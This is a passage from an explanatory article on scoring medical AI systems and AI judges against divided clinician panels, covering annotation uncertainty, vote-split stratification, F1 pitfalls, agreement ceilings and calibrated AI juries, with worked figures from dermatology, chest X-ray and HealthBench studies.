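| 4-1 | 0.94 | 0.98 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 3-2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 |

The AI's uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is its average accuracy across the draws. If raters vote 3-2 for yes on a suggestion and reliability is set to 5, an AI that answers yes scores 0.69 and one that answers no scores 0.31. With unlimited reliability, the method gives the same result as majority rule. A 5-0 vote has a certainty of 1 at every reliability setting, because the statistical model gives no weight to an answer that no rater chose.

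#### Hemangioma or melanoma?

Skin diagnoses are more complicated because each dermatologist may list several conditions and rank some of them equally. In one case from Stutz and colleagues, six dermatologists considered a lesion that might have been a hemangioma (a growth of blood vessels) or a melanoma.

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Hemangioma | Melanoma |
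| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical nevus | |
| 3 | Hemangioma | Melanocytic nevus, melanoma or bruising | |
| 4 | Hemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Hemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic nevus |

The usual way to combine such lists is inverse rank normalisation. A first choice earns 1 point, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3, and tied conditions share the points. Hemangioma gets 2.83 of the 8.67 points, or 33%, and melanoma gets 2.33, or 27%. The reference label is therefore hemangioma, even though melanoma is more dangerous and appears on five of the six lists, compared with four for hemangioma.

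Suppose one AI suggests atypical nevus, hemangioma and melanocytic nevus, while another suggests hemangioma, melanocytic nevus and melanoma. Conventional scoring marks both correct because both include hemangioma. Stutz and colleagues' simpler model, which adds random variation to the inverse-rank scores, scores the first AI 0.52 and the second 0.99.

Stutz and colleagues prefer the Plackett-Luce model because inverse rank normalisation handles ties in an unintuitive way. Plackett-Luce gives the two AIs scores of 0.70 and 1. It treats a dermatologist's list as a series of draws without replacement, in which more plausible conditions tend to come out earlier. If the plausibilities were 0.4 for hemangioma, 0.3 for melanoma and 0.1 for melanocytic nevus, the probability of listing them in that order would be 0.4 × (0.3/0.6) × (0.1/0.3), or about 0.07. The method infers the plausibilities that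 could have produced the lists. Both models rank the two AIs in the same order, but the gap between 0.52 and 0.70 shows how much a score can depend on the model.

#### Results across the dermatology dataset

Stutz and colleagues applied both models to the data from *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, which covers 419 conditions. They scored four AI classifiers against 1,000 draws per case. At a medium reliability, annotation certainty was well below 1 for at least a quarter of the cases. Largely the same cases were uncertain under both models, with a correlation of 0.9.

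Top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which a classifier's first three diagnoses include the reference diagnosis. For one classifier, it varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Conventional scoring typically gave higher accuracy than the average across draws. An evaluator should therefore be cautious about one classifier's two-point lead over another on this dataset, though the lead might be more stable than either score if the draws raise or lower both together.

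Accuracy fell much further when a classifier's top two or three diagnoses had to match the whole top two or three in the sampled reference. This stricter criterion also changed the ranking of the classifiers. Matching more than the top diagnosis matters for an AI that gives doctors a differential diagnosis, since a dangerous condition in second place may determine which test they order.

Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases still had evidence for more than one level. Anyone reporting accuracy on "high-risk cases" must therefore decide whether to include the possible melanoma. The conventional label would exclude it, because that label is hemangioma, which Stutz and colleagues class as medium risk.

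#### What the evaluator still has to assume

The evaluator chooses the reliability parameter, and the votes on a single case don't determine it. A 3-2 label has a certainty of 0.69 at a reliability of 5 and 0.92 at a reliability of 50. Stutz and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge or rating data to set the parameter, or reporting results across a range of values. Reporting a range seems safer, because an evaluator who picks one value after seeing the scores can make the AI's result look more or less certain. If one AI leads at every reasonable value, the choice doesn't affect the comparison.

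The method also only partly separates annotation uncertainty from inherent uncertainty. In principle, variation between draws represents annotation uncertainty, and the spread of probability across conditions within a draw represents inherent uncertainty. Suppose hundreds of dermatologists split 55% to 45% between hemangioma and melanoma. With a high reliability, nearly every draw would put hemangioma first, so annotation certainty would be close to 1 even though the diagnosis was almost evenly balanced. A low certainty is also hard to interpret, because the model uses only the votes.

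The method also cannot detect a mistake that all the raters share. If all six dermatologists had wrongly listed only hemangioma, an AI that correctly suggested melanoma alone would score zero against all 1,000 references.

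## Reading an AI's score against a divided panel

An AI that matches a panel's majority on 80% of items may be doing better or worse than a typical clinician, depending on how often the panel was divided. When clinicians split 3-2, another clinician will often side with the minority. Having many such items in a test therefore lowers clinicians' scores and narrows the gap between good and poor judges.

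### What another clinician would score

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* models this with a biased coin. If a share *p* of the panel voted for the majority answer, the model assumes that another clinician from the same pool would give that answer with probability *p*:

expected accuracy = *p*

A new clinician should therefore match every 5-0 label, 80% of 4-1 labels and 60% of 3-2 labels. Of the 100 suggestions, 60 had 5-0 votes, 25 had 4-1 votes and 15 had 3-2 votes, so the clinician's expected accuracy is 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.6, or 0.89.

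An AI can be compared with this figure only if it classifies each suggestion as relevant or not, as the clinicians did. An AI that matches the majority on 80 of the 100 suggestions is nine points behind a typical clinician. On a harder set, with 20 unanimous votes, 30 votes of 4-1 and 50 of 3-2, a clinician would be expected to score only 74%, so an AI with the same 80% would be six points ahead.

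A coin toss scores about 50% on either set. A clinician's expected score is higher than that by 50 percentage points on unanimous items, 30 on 4-1 items and only 10 on 3-2 items.

Luck also affects the score, especially when there are few items. The standard error of a clinician's score on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about three percentage points for the 100 suggestions. On 100 items that all split 3-2, a clinician has about one chance in 60,000 of scoring 80% or more. On ten such items the chance is 17%, and someone answering by coin toss would have a 5% chance.

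Vote shares from five clinicians overstate how often a sixth would match the majority, because each clinician's own vote helps decide that majority. If clinicians as a whole were evenly divided on an item, five of them would still produce a majority, with an average share of 69%, but a sixth would match it only half the time. Comparing each clinician with the other four, and counting ties as half a match, gives 0.845 for the 100 suggestions instead of 0.89. Four votes are a slightly less stable reference than five, so the figure for a sixth clinician probably lies between the two.

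In practice the overstatement can be small. In the chest X-ray data, five radiologists set the labels for nine findings and three others read the same images. The vote shares predict an average accuracy of 87%, and the three other radiologists averaged 86%.

### Why rare findings have low F1 scores

Evaluators often report F1 instead of accuracy, because accuracy can be high for an AI that never finds a rare disease. F1 combines precision (the share of the AI's positive answers that the reference confirms) with recall (the share of the reference's positives that the AI finds). If *m* is the share of items with a positive majority label, the coin model gives:

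expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a rare finding and a clinician agrees with the majority 90% of the time. The clinician finds nine of the ten and misses one, but also raises 99 false alarms among the other 990 images. F1 is 18 / (18 + 1 + 99), or 0.15. If half the images showed the finding, the same clinician would have an F1 of 0.90.

The formula assumes that clinicians depart from the majority equally often on positive and negative items, which is doubtful for rare findings. It is also very sensitive to *p* when agreement is nearly perfect. A unanimous vote would make both *p* and expected F1 equal to 1, so the researchers set *p* to 0.97 instead. Of the 394 chest X-rays on which the five radiologists were unanimous about pneumonia, only two were positive. Expected F1 is 0.25 if *p* is 0.97 but would be 0.50 if *p* were 0.99. The three other radiologists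 had an average F1 of 0.34.

F1 even depends on which answer is called positive. In the example of 100 suggestions where the majority approved 71, a typical clinician's expected F1 is 0.92 for finding relevant suggestions and 0.81 for finding irrelevant ones. The votes and the accuracy of 0.89 are the same in both cases.

### Chest X-rays by vote split

The researchers tested four general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1) on the 500 chest X-rays. They gave each model each image and asked whether the patient had the condition. The clearest result was for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

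| Vote split on support devices | Images | Gemini 3's accuracy | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 4-1 | 105 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 5-0 | 345 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

Gemini 3 was wrong on more than a quarter of the images where all five radiologists agreed. On the images where they split 3-2, the gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists was only two or three images, so an evaluator who looked only at those might conclude that it was about as good as a radiologist.

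Support devices are an extreme case, though. Averaged over all nine findings, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 3 points on 3-2 votes, 9 points on 4-1 votes and 10 points on unanimous votes. The gap widened mostly between 3-2 and 4-1 votes. Without support devices and one other finding (a widened central chest), it narrows from 7 points on 4-1 votes to 5 on unanimous ones. For the remaining findings, most unanimous votes were that the finding was absent, and Gemini 3 was usually right about those images too.

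*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* also argues that divided items can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one, and may even rank the weak one higher. On the 3-2 images, Gemini 2.5 had a higher average F1 than Gemini 3 (0.59 against 0.53), although it did worse on unanimous images (0.39 against 0.48). But the reversal disappears when the models are compared by accuracy, with Gemini 3 ahead on both the 3-2 images (0.61 against 0.48) and the unanimous ones (0.85 against 0.63).

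The reason is probably that Gemini 2.5 gave positive answers more readily. When half of the labels are positive, a model that gives a positive answer every time has an accuracy of 0.50 but an F1 of 0.67. Part of the apparent effect of uncertainty therefore comes from the metric.

Results from outside medicine suggest that divided items can distinguish between models if there are enough items. One reanalysis used a large test in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, with five annotators per item. Four models scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on 1,599 items where three of the five annotators agreed, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on 5,759 unanimous items. The spread was almost twice as wide on the unanimous items, but the models ranked in the same order on both sets. A medical evaluation with 50 divided images couldn't detect such small differences.

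### An enlarged heart on six images

For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), Gemini 3's F1 was only 0.02 below the radiologists' across all 500 images in the study, but 0.35 below on the unanimous images. This suggests a serious weakness that was not visible in the overall score. The accuracy figures show a much smaller contrast.

| Vote split on an enlarged heart | Images | Majority said enlarged | F1: Gemini 3 | F1: radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | Accuracy: radiologists | Accuracy of always saying no |
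|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2 | 142 | 72 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 4-1 | 196 | 73 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 5-0 | 162 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The F1 gap of 0.35 is based on six positive images. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 found four of them, missed two and raised 13 false alarms. Finding one more would have raised its F1 to 0.42, and finding one fewer would have lowered it to 0.27. The accuracy gap on the same images is 0.07, about the same as on the 4-1 images.

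F1 is also hard to compare between rows because the share of positive images falls from about half among the 3-2 images to 4% among the unanimous ones. The expected F1 from guessing by coin toss falls with it, from 0.50 to 0.07. The F1 gap between a radiologist and a weaker reader would therefore tend to grow even if the gap in their accuracy stayed the same.

But accuracy can mislead here too. On the unanimous images, Gemini 3.1 had an accuracy of 0.96 and an F1 of zero, the same scores a model would get by labelling every image negative. For a stratum with six positive images, the most informative report is a count of how many of them the AI found and how many false alarms it raised.

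### Mammograms and skin photographs

The researchers also reanalysed around 200,000 published mammogram readings from a study of a proprietary AI. Two doctors read each mammogram without the AI's help, and a third opinion settled disagreements. When the two doctors had disagreed, the AI's accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for a human reader. When they had agreed, the AI's accuracy was 0.58, compared with 1.00 for a human reader.

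The researchers simulated that human reader by picking one of the existing labels at random, because no other doctor had read the mammograms. When the doctors agreed, the picked label always matched the reference, so the simulated reader couldn't be wrong. The gap of 0.42 on these cases therefore means only that the AI disagreed with 42% of the unanimous labels, and an error rate that high may partly reflect how the researchers converted its output into "normal" or "suspicious". The increase in the gap from 0.25 can't show that real doctors do better on unanimous cases.

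Skin photographs provide a better comparison. Rikhye and colleagues used the same three-person panel as the reference for scoring both the AI and the Stanford dermatologists who had originally assessed each case. The table gives top-3 accuracy.

| Panel of three | Clinic photos: AI | Clinic photos: dermatologists | Patients' photos: AI | Patients' photos: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
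| Two agreed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| None agreed | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

On photographs taken in clinics, the dermatologists led the AI by ten points when the panel was unanimous and were level with it otherwise. The overall gap was about five points, which understates how far the AI trailed on clear cases. The pattern is the same as for support devices, and here the comparison was with real clinicians outside the panel.

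On photographs taken by patients, the dermatologists' lead also shrank as the panel became more divided, from 23 points to 11. An 11-point lead is still large, so scores can still distinguish a better diagnostician from a worse one in some cases where the panel is divided. This may be partly because the scoring allows three attempts per case. A dermatologist can include the panel's top diagnosis without ranking it first, so the coin model's predictions don't apply directly.

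### Is agreement a ceiling on performance?

According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, the expected accuracy on items with a vote share of 0.6 is 60% for any classifier, human or machine. This is a version of an old belief that an AI can't score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) searched for the source of this belief with help from a professional search service. They found prominent researchers who asserted it, but none who cited evidence.

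Boguslav and Cohen found 20 language-processing systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. One system was designed to detect signs of deception in trial testimony, a task on which people did only slightly better than chance. Such systems were unusual. In the full collection, the median system score was 0.64 and the median agreement was 0.75. Systems also tended to score higher on tasks where people agreed more, so agreement may help predict performance even though it isn't a limit.

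*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show how a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled the same 100 test items. Each said yes with a probability that depended on the item, so they sometimes differed by chance. A model learned from 1,000 other labels the two had given. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' average against each other was 0.58.

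The model did better because it always gave the more likely answer. If two annotators each give that answer 80% of the time, they will agree with each other on 68% of items, since either can give the less likely answer. A model that always gives the more likely answer will agree with each of them on 80%.

The model usually still won when the two annotators had different thresholds for saying yes, because it learned a compromise between them. It lost in some of the simulations where the annotators used information the model didn't have, particularly if its answers were also partly random. An AI that sees only a photograph might similarly fall short of dermatologists who also know the patient's history.

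*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* responds that a model could outscore people by chance when labels are this uncertain. Chance could explain a single result on 100 items, but Richie and colleagues averaged over 100 simulations and found a difference far too large to be luck.

The chest X-rays also contain counterexamples. On the 76 images where the panel split 3-2 about edema (fluid in the lungs), Gemini 3 scored 75% and the radiologists 60%. This might be luck, since it is the best of 36 results for four models and nine findings. A more decisive example requires no AI. On the 81 images where the panel split 3-2 about consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, the majority said no 59 times. Someone who always said no without looking at the images would score 73%, well above the supposed limit of 60%.

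How high an AI can score on divided items depends on why they are divided. In the earlier example, where half of the suggestions are relevant and each clinician is independently right 80% of the time, an AI that is always right would score 0.80 on 3-2 votes, compared with 0.68 for another clinician. Most of these splits come from clinicians' random mistakes, and the majority is usually right. If clinicians as a whole were evenly divided on a suggestion, the majority among any five would be a matter of chance, and no AI could expect to match it more than half the time. The share of votes is therefore a reasonable estimate of another clinician's score, but an AI could score higher.

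The idea of a ceiling is even weaker when the truth can be established without the panel. In the cervical cancer study, the senior readers almost always agreed but missed nearly a quarter of the cancers in lymph nodes. An AI that found those cancers would lose marks if it were scored against the readers' opinions instead of the tissue samples.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. That bound can fail when the AI and the panel make the same mistakes. Suppose that on yes/no questions an AI is right 95% of the time and the panel's majority is right 94% of the time. If their errors are independent, the AI will match the majority about 90% of the time, so its score will understate its accuracy. If the AI is wrong only on items where the majority is wrong too, it will match the majority 99%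 of the time, and its score will be too high.

If the panel is judging relevance, an AI could still predict clinicians' usual opinion better than any one of them does, but an evaluator could not show that the AI was right where all the clinicians were wrong.

### A reference that is only 70% reproducible

An evaluator can recruit two panels to find out how much a score depends on which panel is used. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings and divided the radiologists into two panels of three. For every finding, the two panels' majority votes agreed with each other more than individual radiologists did. Online discussion within each panel improved agreement further for some findings.

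If two equally good panels would give the same yes/no label to only 70% of items, an AI that matches one panel 70% of the time is doing as well as the other panel. If the panels' errors are independent, each panel must be right about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.70. An AI whose errors are also independent would score as follows against one panel.

| AI's true accuracy | Expected match with the panel |
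|---|---|
| 100% | 82% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 70% | 63% |

A perfect AI would appear to be wrong on nearly one item in five. The ten-point difference between the second and third AIs shrinks to about six points. If the evaluator tested those two AIs on separate sets of items, they would need about four times as many items as with perfect labels to show that one was better.

In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) used simulation to study what an evaluator can measure at a given level of agreement. He concluded that a common dataset for detecting controversial topics could no longer distinguish between the best methods with confidence, and that further progress would require more labels at the same level of agreement. Medical evaluators could likewise collect more items instead of trying to make clinicians agree.

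*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* allows claims of accuracy only when the substitute for the gold standard is highly correlated with the clinical outcome. Otherwise, it allows only claims of agreement. An AI that matches 75% of the labels in the example above has 75% agreement with one panel. Calling this 75% accuracy would imply that the AI is wrong in 25% of cases, when it may be wrong in only 10%.

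### What to report for each vote split

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* recommends stratified evaluation, or reporting an AI's score separately for each level of agreement, whenever experts themselves score poorly. For yes/no questions, it suggests that an overall score below 80% is not a reliable basis for judging a model. Stratifying can also be worthwhile above that threshold. For example, Gemini 3's overall accuracy for consolidation was 85%, but answering no for every image would have scored 94%.

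The paper recommends that evaluators report the vote share, the number of raters, the number of items and the share of positive labels for each stratum. The problems with the cardiomegaly and mammogram results suggest that they should report slightly more than this.

| Figure for each vote split | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Number of items, and of raters per item | Whether the score could be due to luck |
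| Number of majority labels for each answer | Whether F1 rests on a handful of positives |
| Items the AI found, missed and wrongly flagged | Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 |
| Score of clinicians outside the panel on the same items | How the AI compares with a real clinician |
| Score from always giving the more common answer | Whether the AI did better than it could without looking |
| Gap between AI and clinicians, with a confidence interval | Whether the gap really differs between strata |

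If no outside clinicians are available, the evaluator can compare each panel member with the others, as in the calculation that gave 0.845. This is better than simulating a clinician from the votes that set the labels.

The counts need to be consistent because readers may want to combine strata or recalculate the overall score. Rikhye and colleagues report that the clinic photographs on which no dermatologists agreed make up 40.7% of the data, but they also report them as 284 of 1,681 patients, which is 17%. The width of the published confidence intervals suggests that the 40.7% figure is closer to the truth.

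Scores on small strata will often be inconclusive. Only 15 of the 100 suggestions in the running example split 3-2, so a clinician's expected score of 60% on them has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. An AI could score anywhere from 40% to 80% on them without clearly differing from a clinician. To halve the standard error, the evaluator would need 60 suggestions with 3-2 votes. If the panel split 3-2 at the same rate, it would have to judge 400 suggestions in all.

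## Comparing AI with clinicians' agreement among themselves

An evaluator can also compare an AI with clinicians without choosing a reference label, by checking whether the AI agrees with clinicians as often as they agree with each other. Researchers use this comparison to argue that an AI is as good as a clinician, both for AI systems that diagnose patients and for AI judges, which are language models that rate another AI's output in place of a clinician. If two clinicians give the same diagnosis in 60% of cases, and the AI gives the same diagnosis as a clinician in 60% of cases, the AI agrees with the panel as often as a clinician does, but it may not be as accurate. Sharing the clinicians' mistakes raises an AI's agreement with them, and being right when most of them are wrong lowers it.

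### Relative precision and recall

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) turned the comparison into a score. Seven resident physicians read 360 chats between a doctor and a patient and gave three diagnoses for each. In half of the chats, two experts acted out a scenario, and the one playing the patient knew the disease. In the other half, an actor played the patient and a language model played the doctor. Eight language models then gave diagnoses for the same chats.

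For two raters who each list *k* diagnoses in *n* cases:

precision = matching pairs of diagnoses / (*n* × *k*²)

recall = cases with at least one matching pair / *n*

Suppose an AI lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and bronchitis, and a physician lists pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism. Two of the nine possible pairs match, so precision for this case is 0.22 and recall is 1. The relative measures divide the AI's average agreement with the physicians by the physicians' average agreement with one another:

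relative precision = average AI–physician precision / average physician–physician precision

Relative recall is the same ratio for recall. A value above 1 means that the AI agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with each other.

| Model | Relative precision, first diagnosis | Relative recall, three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-72B | 1.00 | 1.06 |
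| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Llama-405B | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Kopanichuk and colleagues consider DeepSeek-V3 the most reliable candidate for supporting clinical decisions, though they think its lead over GPT-4o is too small to matter. Newer models have overtaken these models, but evaluators can apply the method to any system.

The scores also depend on a computer program used to classify whether two differently worded diagnoses meant the same thing. It was right on 98% of test pairs, but its published error rates imply that only about a tenth of those pairs really matched, so labeling every pair "no match" would have been right about 90% of the time. About one in eleven of the pairs it labeled as matches was wrong. In one published example of a match, pelvic inflammatory disease is paired with interstitial cystitis, a different condition that affects the bladder. Such errors cancel out of the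 ratio only if they are as common when comparing two physicians' diagnoses as when comparing a physician's with an AI's.

### Why a value above 1 may not mean better diagnosis

Richie and colleagues showed in simulations that a model that always gives the more common answer can agree with people more than they agree with each other. If physicians split 60% to 40% between two plausible diagnoses, two of them will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and the model will agree with a physician 60% of the time. Its relative precision is 0.60/0.52, or 1.15, the same as DeepSeek-V3's score. This calculation doesn't depend on which diagnosis is correct.

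| What the AI does | Relative precision if most physicians are right | Relative precision if most physicians are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the common diagnosis | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Always gives the correct diagnosis | 1.15 | 0.77 |

If most physicians are wrong, an AI that is always wrong scores 1.15, higher than the 0.77 for an AI that is always right. This happens because the score rises as the AI's answers get closer to the physicians' usual opinion, so a high score is a good sign only to the extent that the usual opinion is correct.

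Kopanichuk and colleagues found that each model's agreement with physicians varied less from one physician to the next than the physicians' agreement with each other did. We would expect this if the models tended to give the most common answer, but also if they were good at diagnosis.

The highest possible score also depends on how the dissenting physicians answer. If the other 40% all gave different diagnoses, two physicians would agree only 36% of the time, and an AI that gave the most common diagnosis would score 1.67. A score of 1.15 is therefore not equivalent across different sets of cases.

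The scripts for half of the chats specified a disease. Scoring the models and the physicians against that disease would show whether the models that agreed most with physicians were also right most often. This scoring wouldn't settle every case, because a short chat may not contain enough information to identify the disease.

### Dividing the best match by the worst

Kopanichuk and colleagues also define an "optimistic" version of the score. It divides the AI's agreement with its closest physician by the agreement between the two physicians who agree least. A hardness setting *H*, between 0 and 1, blends the two versions:

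relative precision = ((1 − *H*) × best AI match + *H* × average AI match) / ((1 − *H*) × worst physician match + *H* × average physician match)

Setting *H* to 1 gives the average version in the table above, and setting it to 0 gives the optimistic one. They regard an optimistic score above 1 as evidence that a model can be counted among the experts, because it differs from them less than the most unusual expert does.

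This is a very lenient test, because it compares the AI's highest agreement with any physician to the lowest agreement between any two physicians. Suppose physicians A and B agree on 60% of cases, while C agrees with A on 30% and with B on 35%. An AI agrees with A on 32%, with B on 20% and with C on 15%. Its average score is 0.54, but its optimistic score is 0.32/0.30, or 1.07, so it passes. Without C on the panel, its optimistic score would be 0.53 and it would fail.

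One unusual physician can therefore be enough to let the AI pass. Adding physicians can raise the AI's best match with a physician or lower the worst match between two physicians, but never the reverse, so it can make the test easier but not harder. With seven physicians, the denominator is the lowest agreement among 21 pairs. All eight models passed on their first diagnosis, including three with an average score of 0.88. To judge whether an AI belongs on a panel, an evaluator could instead rank its average agreement against each physician's average.

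### Choosing a fair comparison for AI judges

Evaluators usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with clinicians' verdicts on the same answers. The result can depend on whether they use individual clinicians' verdicts or the majority verdict.

Ten physicians judged answers in MedQADE, a German benchmark by Philipp and colleagues. The average kappa was 0.61 between two individual physicians but 0.709 between one physician and the majority of the other nine, because a majority is less affected by any one person's slips. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority of all ten. The fair comparison is with 0.709, which also measures agreement with a majority. The AI was slightly behind on that comparison, by much less than the margin of error. Comparing 0.694 with 0.61 instead would make the AI appear to have outperformed the physicians.

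More recently, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, used HealthBench's physician-graded items to test Gemma-4-31B as a judge. They scored each physician against the others who had graded the same item. Gemma's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

However, a judge can match physicians' agreement with one another and still give quite different scores from other judges. Gemma gave answers from the model gpt-oss-120b a HealthBench score of 59.9%, while another AI judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave the same answers 69.3%. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had given the model 53.0% on a separate run. Gemma gave higher scores than GPT-4.1 overall but lower scores on the criteria that physicians had agreed on as a group, so subtracting a constant would not fix the difference. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues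 sensibly compare models only when the same judge has scored them.

The choice of judge can also change the estimated benefit of an AI tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that warned them of possible errors. Independent physicians reviewed records of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When GPT-4.1 reviewed visits, the reductions were 19% and 22%.

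GPT-4.1 may have been closer to the truth, because false alarms make a relative reduction look smaller. Suppose the tool lowers the true error rate from 30% to 24%, a reduction of 20%. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors but wrongly flags 10% of sound visits will report rates of 34% and 29.2%, a reduction of only 14%. But the tool ran on GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as GPT-4.1. If the two models tend to favor the same care, GPT-4.1 would rate clinicians who followed the tool's advice too highly. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the physicians doesn't show which explanation is right.

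### Matching a low level of agreement

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also asked Gemma which of two answers to a difficult clinical case was better, and compared its choices with those of clinicians. Gemma agreed with the clinicians on which answer was safer about as much as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.311 and 0.306, respectively).

Matching the clinicians means little here, because their own agreement was so low. For a yes/no question with balanced answers and independent errors, the kappa between raters with accuracies *a* and *b* is:

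kappa = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

If the safety question had worked this way, a kappa of 0.306 would mean that the clinicians and the AI judge were each right about 78% of the time. A perfect judge would have had a kappa of 0.55 with these clinicians, so a judge with a kappa of 0.31 would have plenty of room for improvement.

If the errors are not independent, the judge could be much less accurate than the clinicians. A judge with 60% accuracy would reach the same kappa if it was wrong on 62% of the items a clinician got wrong. The comparison gives some reason to think that replacing a clinician with Gemma would not make safety ratings less consistent, but it doesn't show that either can reliably identify the safer answer.

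On overall preference, Gemma's kappa with the clinicians was 0.583, but there is no comparable figure for agreement among the clinicians, because the researchers used only the 576 pairs on which all the clinicians had agreed.

An AI judge's average performance can also hide criteria on which it does poorly. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation in Rwanda in which the best AI judges matched experts on only four of 11 criteria.

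### What calibrating an AI jury achieves

Rouillard and colleagues tested a jury of three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) on 3,334 diagnoses for 300 South African hospital cases. For each case, a primary panel of two specialists agreed on the diagnosis. The primary panels then scored 330 of the diagnoses from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, and other panels re-scored 30 of them. The jury's score was the average of the three models' scores. The models saw the primary panel's diagnosis and reasoning, so they were comparing answers rather than diagnosing the patient.

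The jury was on average 0.9 to 1.3 points stricter than the primary panels. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting conversion from one set of scores to another without reversing their order. For example, if the panels typically gave a 4 where a model gave a 3, the model's 3 becomes a 4. The table shows agreement with the primary panels, measured with a form of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

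| What the score measured | Human re-score panels | AI jury | AI jury after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Patient safety | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The jury looks better than the human panels in every row, but the human figures come from only 30 diagnoses. For the main diagnosis, the 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from 0.09 to 0.66. When the researchers compared the calibrated jury and the human panels on the same 30 diagnoses, the jury had the higher kappa for the main diagnosis in 49% of random resamples, about what chance would produce. For clinical reasoning, it had the higher kappa in nearly all of them.

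Calibration also gave the jury an advantage over the re-score panels, whose scores weren't adjusted to match the primary panels' leniency. Calibration can make a judge look accurate even if the judge barely distinguishes between answers. After calibration, the jury's typical error on the differential diagnosis was 1.14 points, compared with 1.8 for the re-score panels. The published figures imply that a judge that gave every differential diagnosis the same average score would have had a typical error of about 1.3 points, which is also lower than the re-score panels' error.

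Calibration can't show whether the jury was too strict or the primary panels too generous. It also hardly changes the order of the scores, so it matters most to an evaluator who needs the scores themselves. The jury's ranking of eight diagnostic systems was already close to the primary panels' ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after. At either value, the two rankings disagree on the order of about three of the 28 pairs of systems.

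### Is a unanimous AI jury like a unanimous panel?

AI judges can share errors, as clinicians can, and there is evidence that they often do. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the primary panel considered a diagnosis dangerous but another rater scored its safety at least three points higher. The published rates imply that the primary panels considered about 95 diagnoses dangerous. At least one of the three models made a severe error on eight of these, and at least two did on five. If the models' errors had been independent, we would expect two or more models to make a severe error on the same diagnosis less than once.

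The jury as a whole made severe errors on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, compared with 16.7% for the re-score panels. This is encouraging, but the human rate comes from only one or two errors. Some of the errors counted against the jury may also have been mistakes by the primary panel. In one case, the panel gave a low safety score because it mistakenly thought the AI had left tuberculosis off its list.

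Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested how reliable a unanimous AI verdict is. He removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and had four AI models respond to each. The same four models then judged whether each response was appropriate, meaning it recognised the gap rather than giving a confident answer. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the 200 responses without seeing the AI verdicts.

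| AI judges who said "appropriate" | Responses | Stricter clinician said "appropriate" | More lenient clinician said "appropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 31 | 74% | 84% |
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 0% | 50% |
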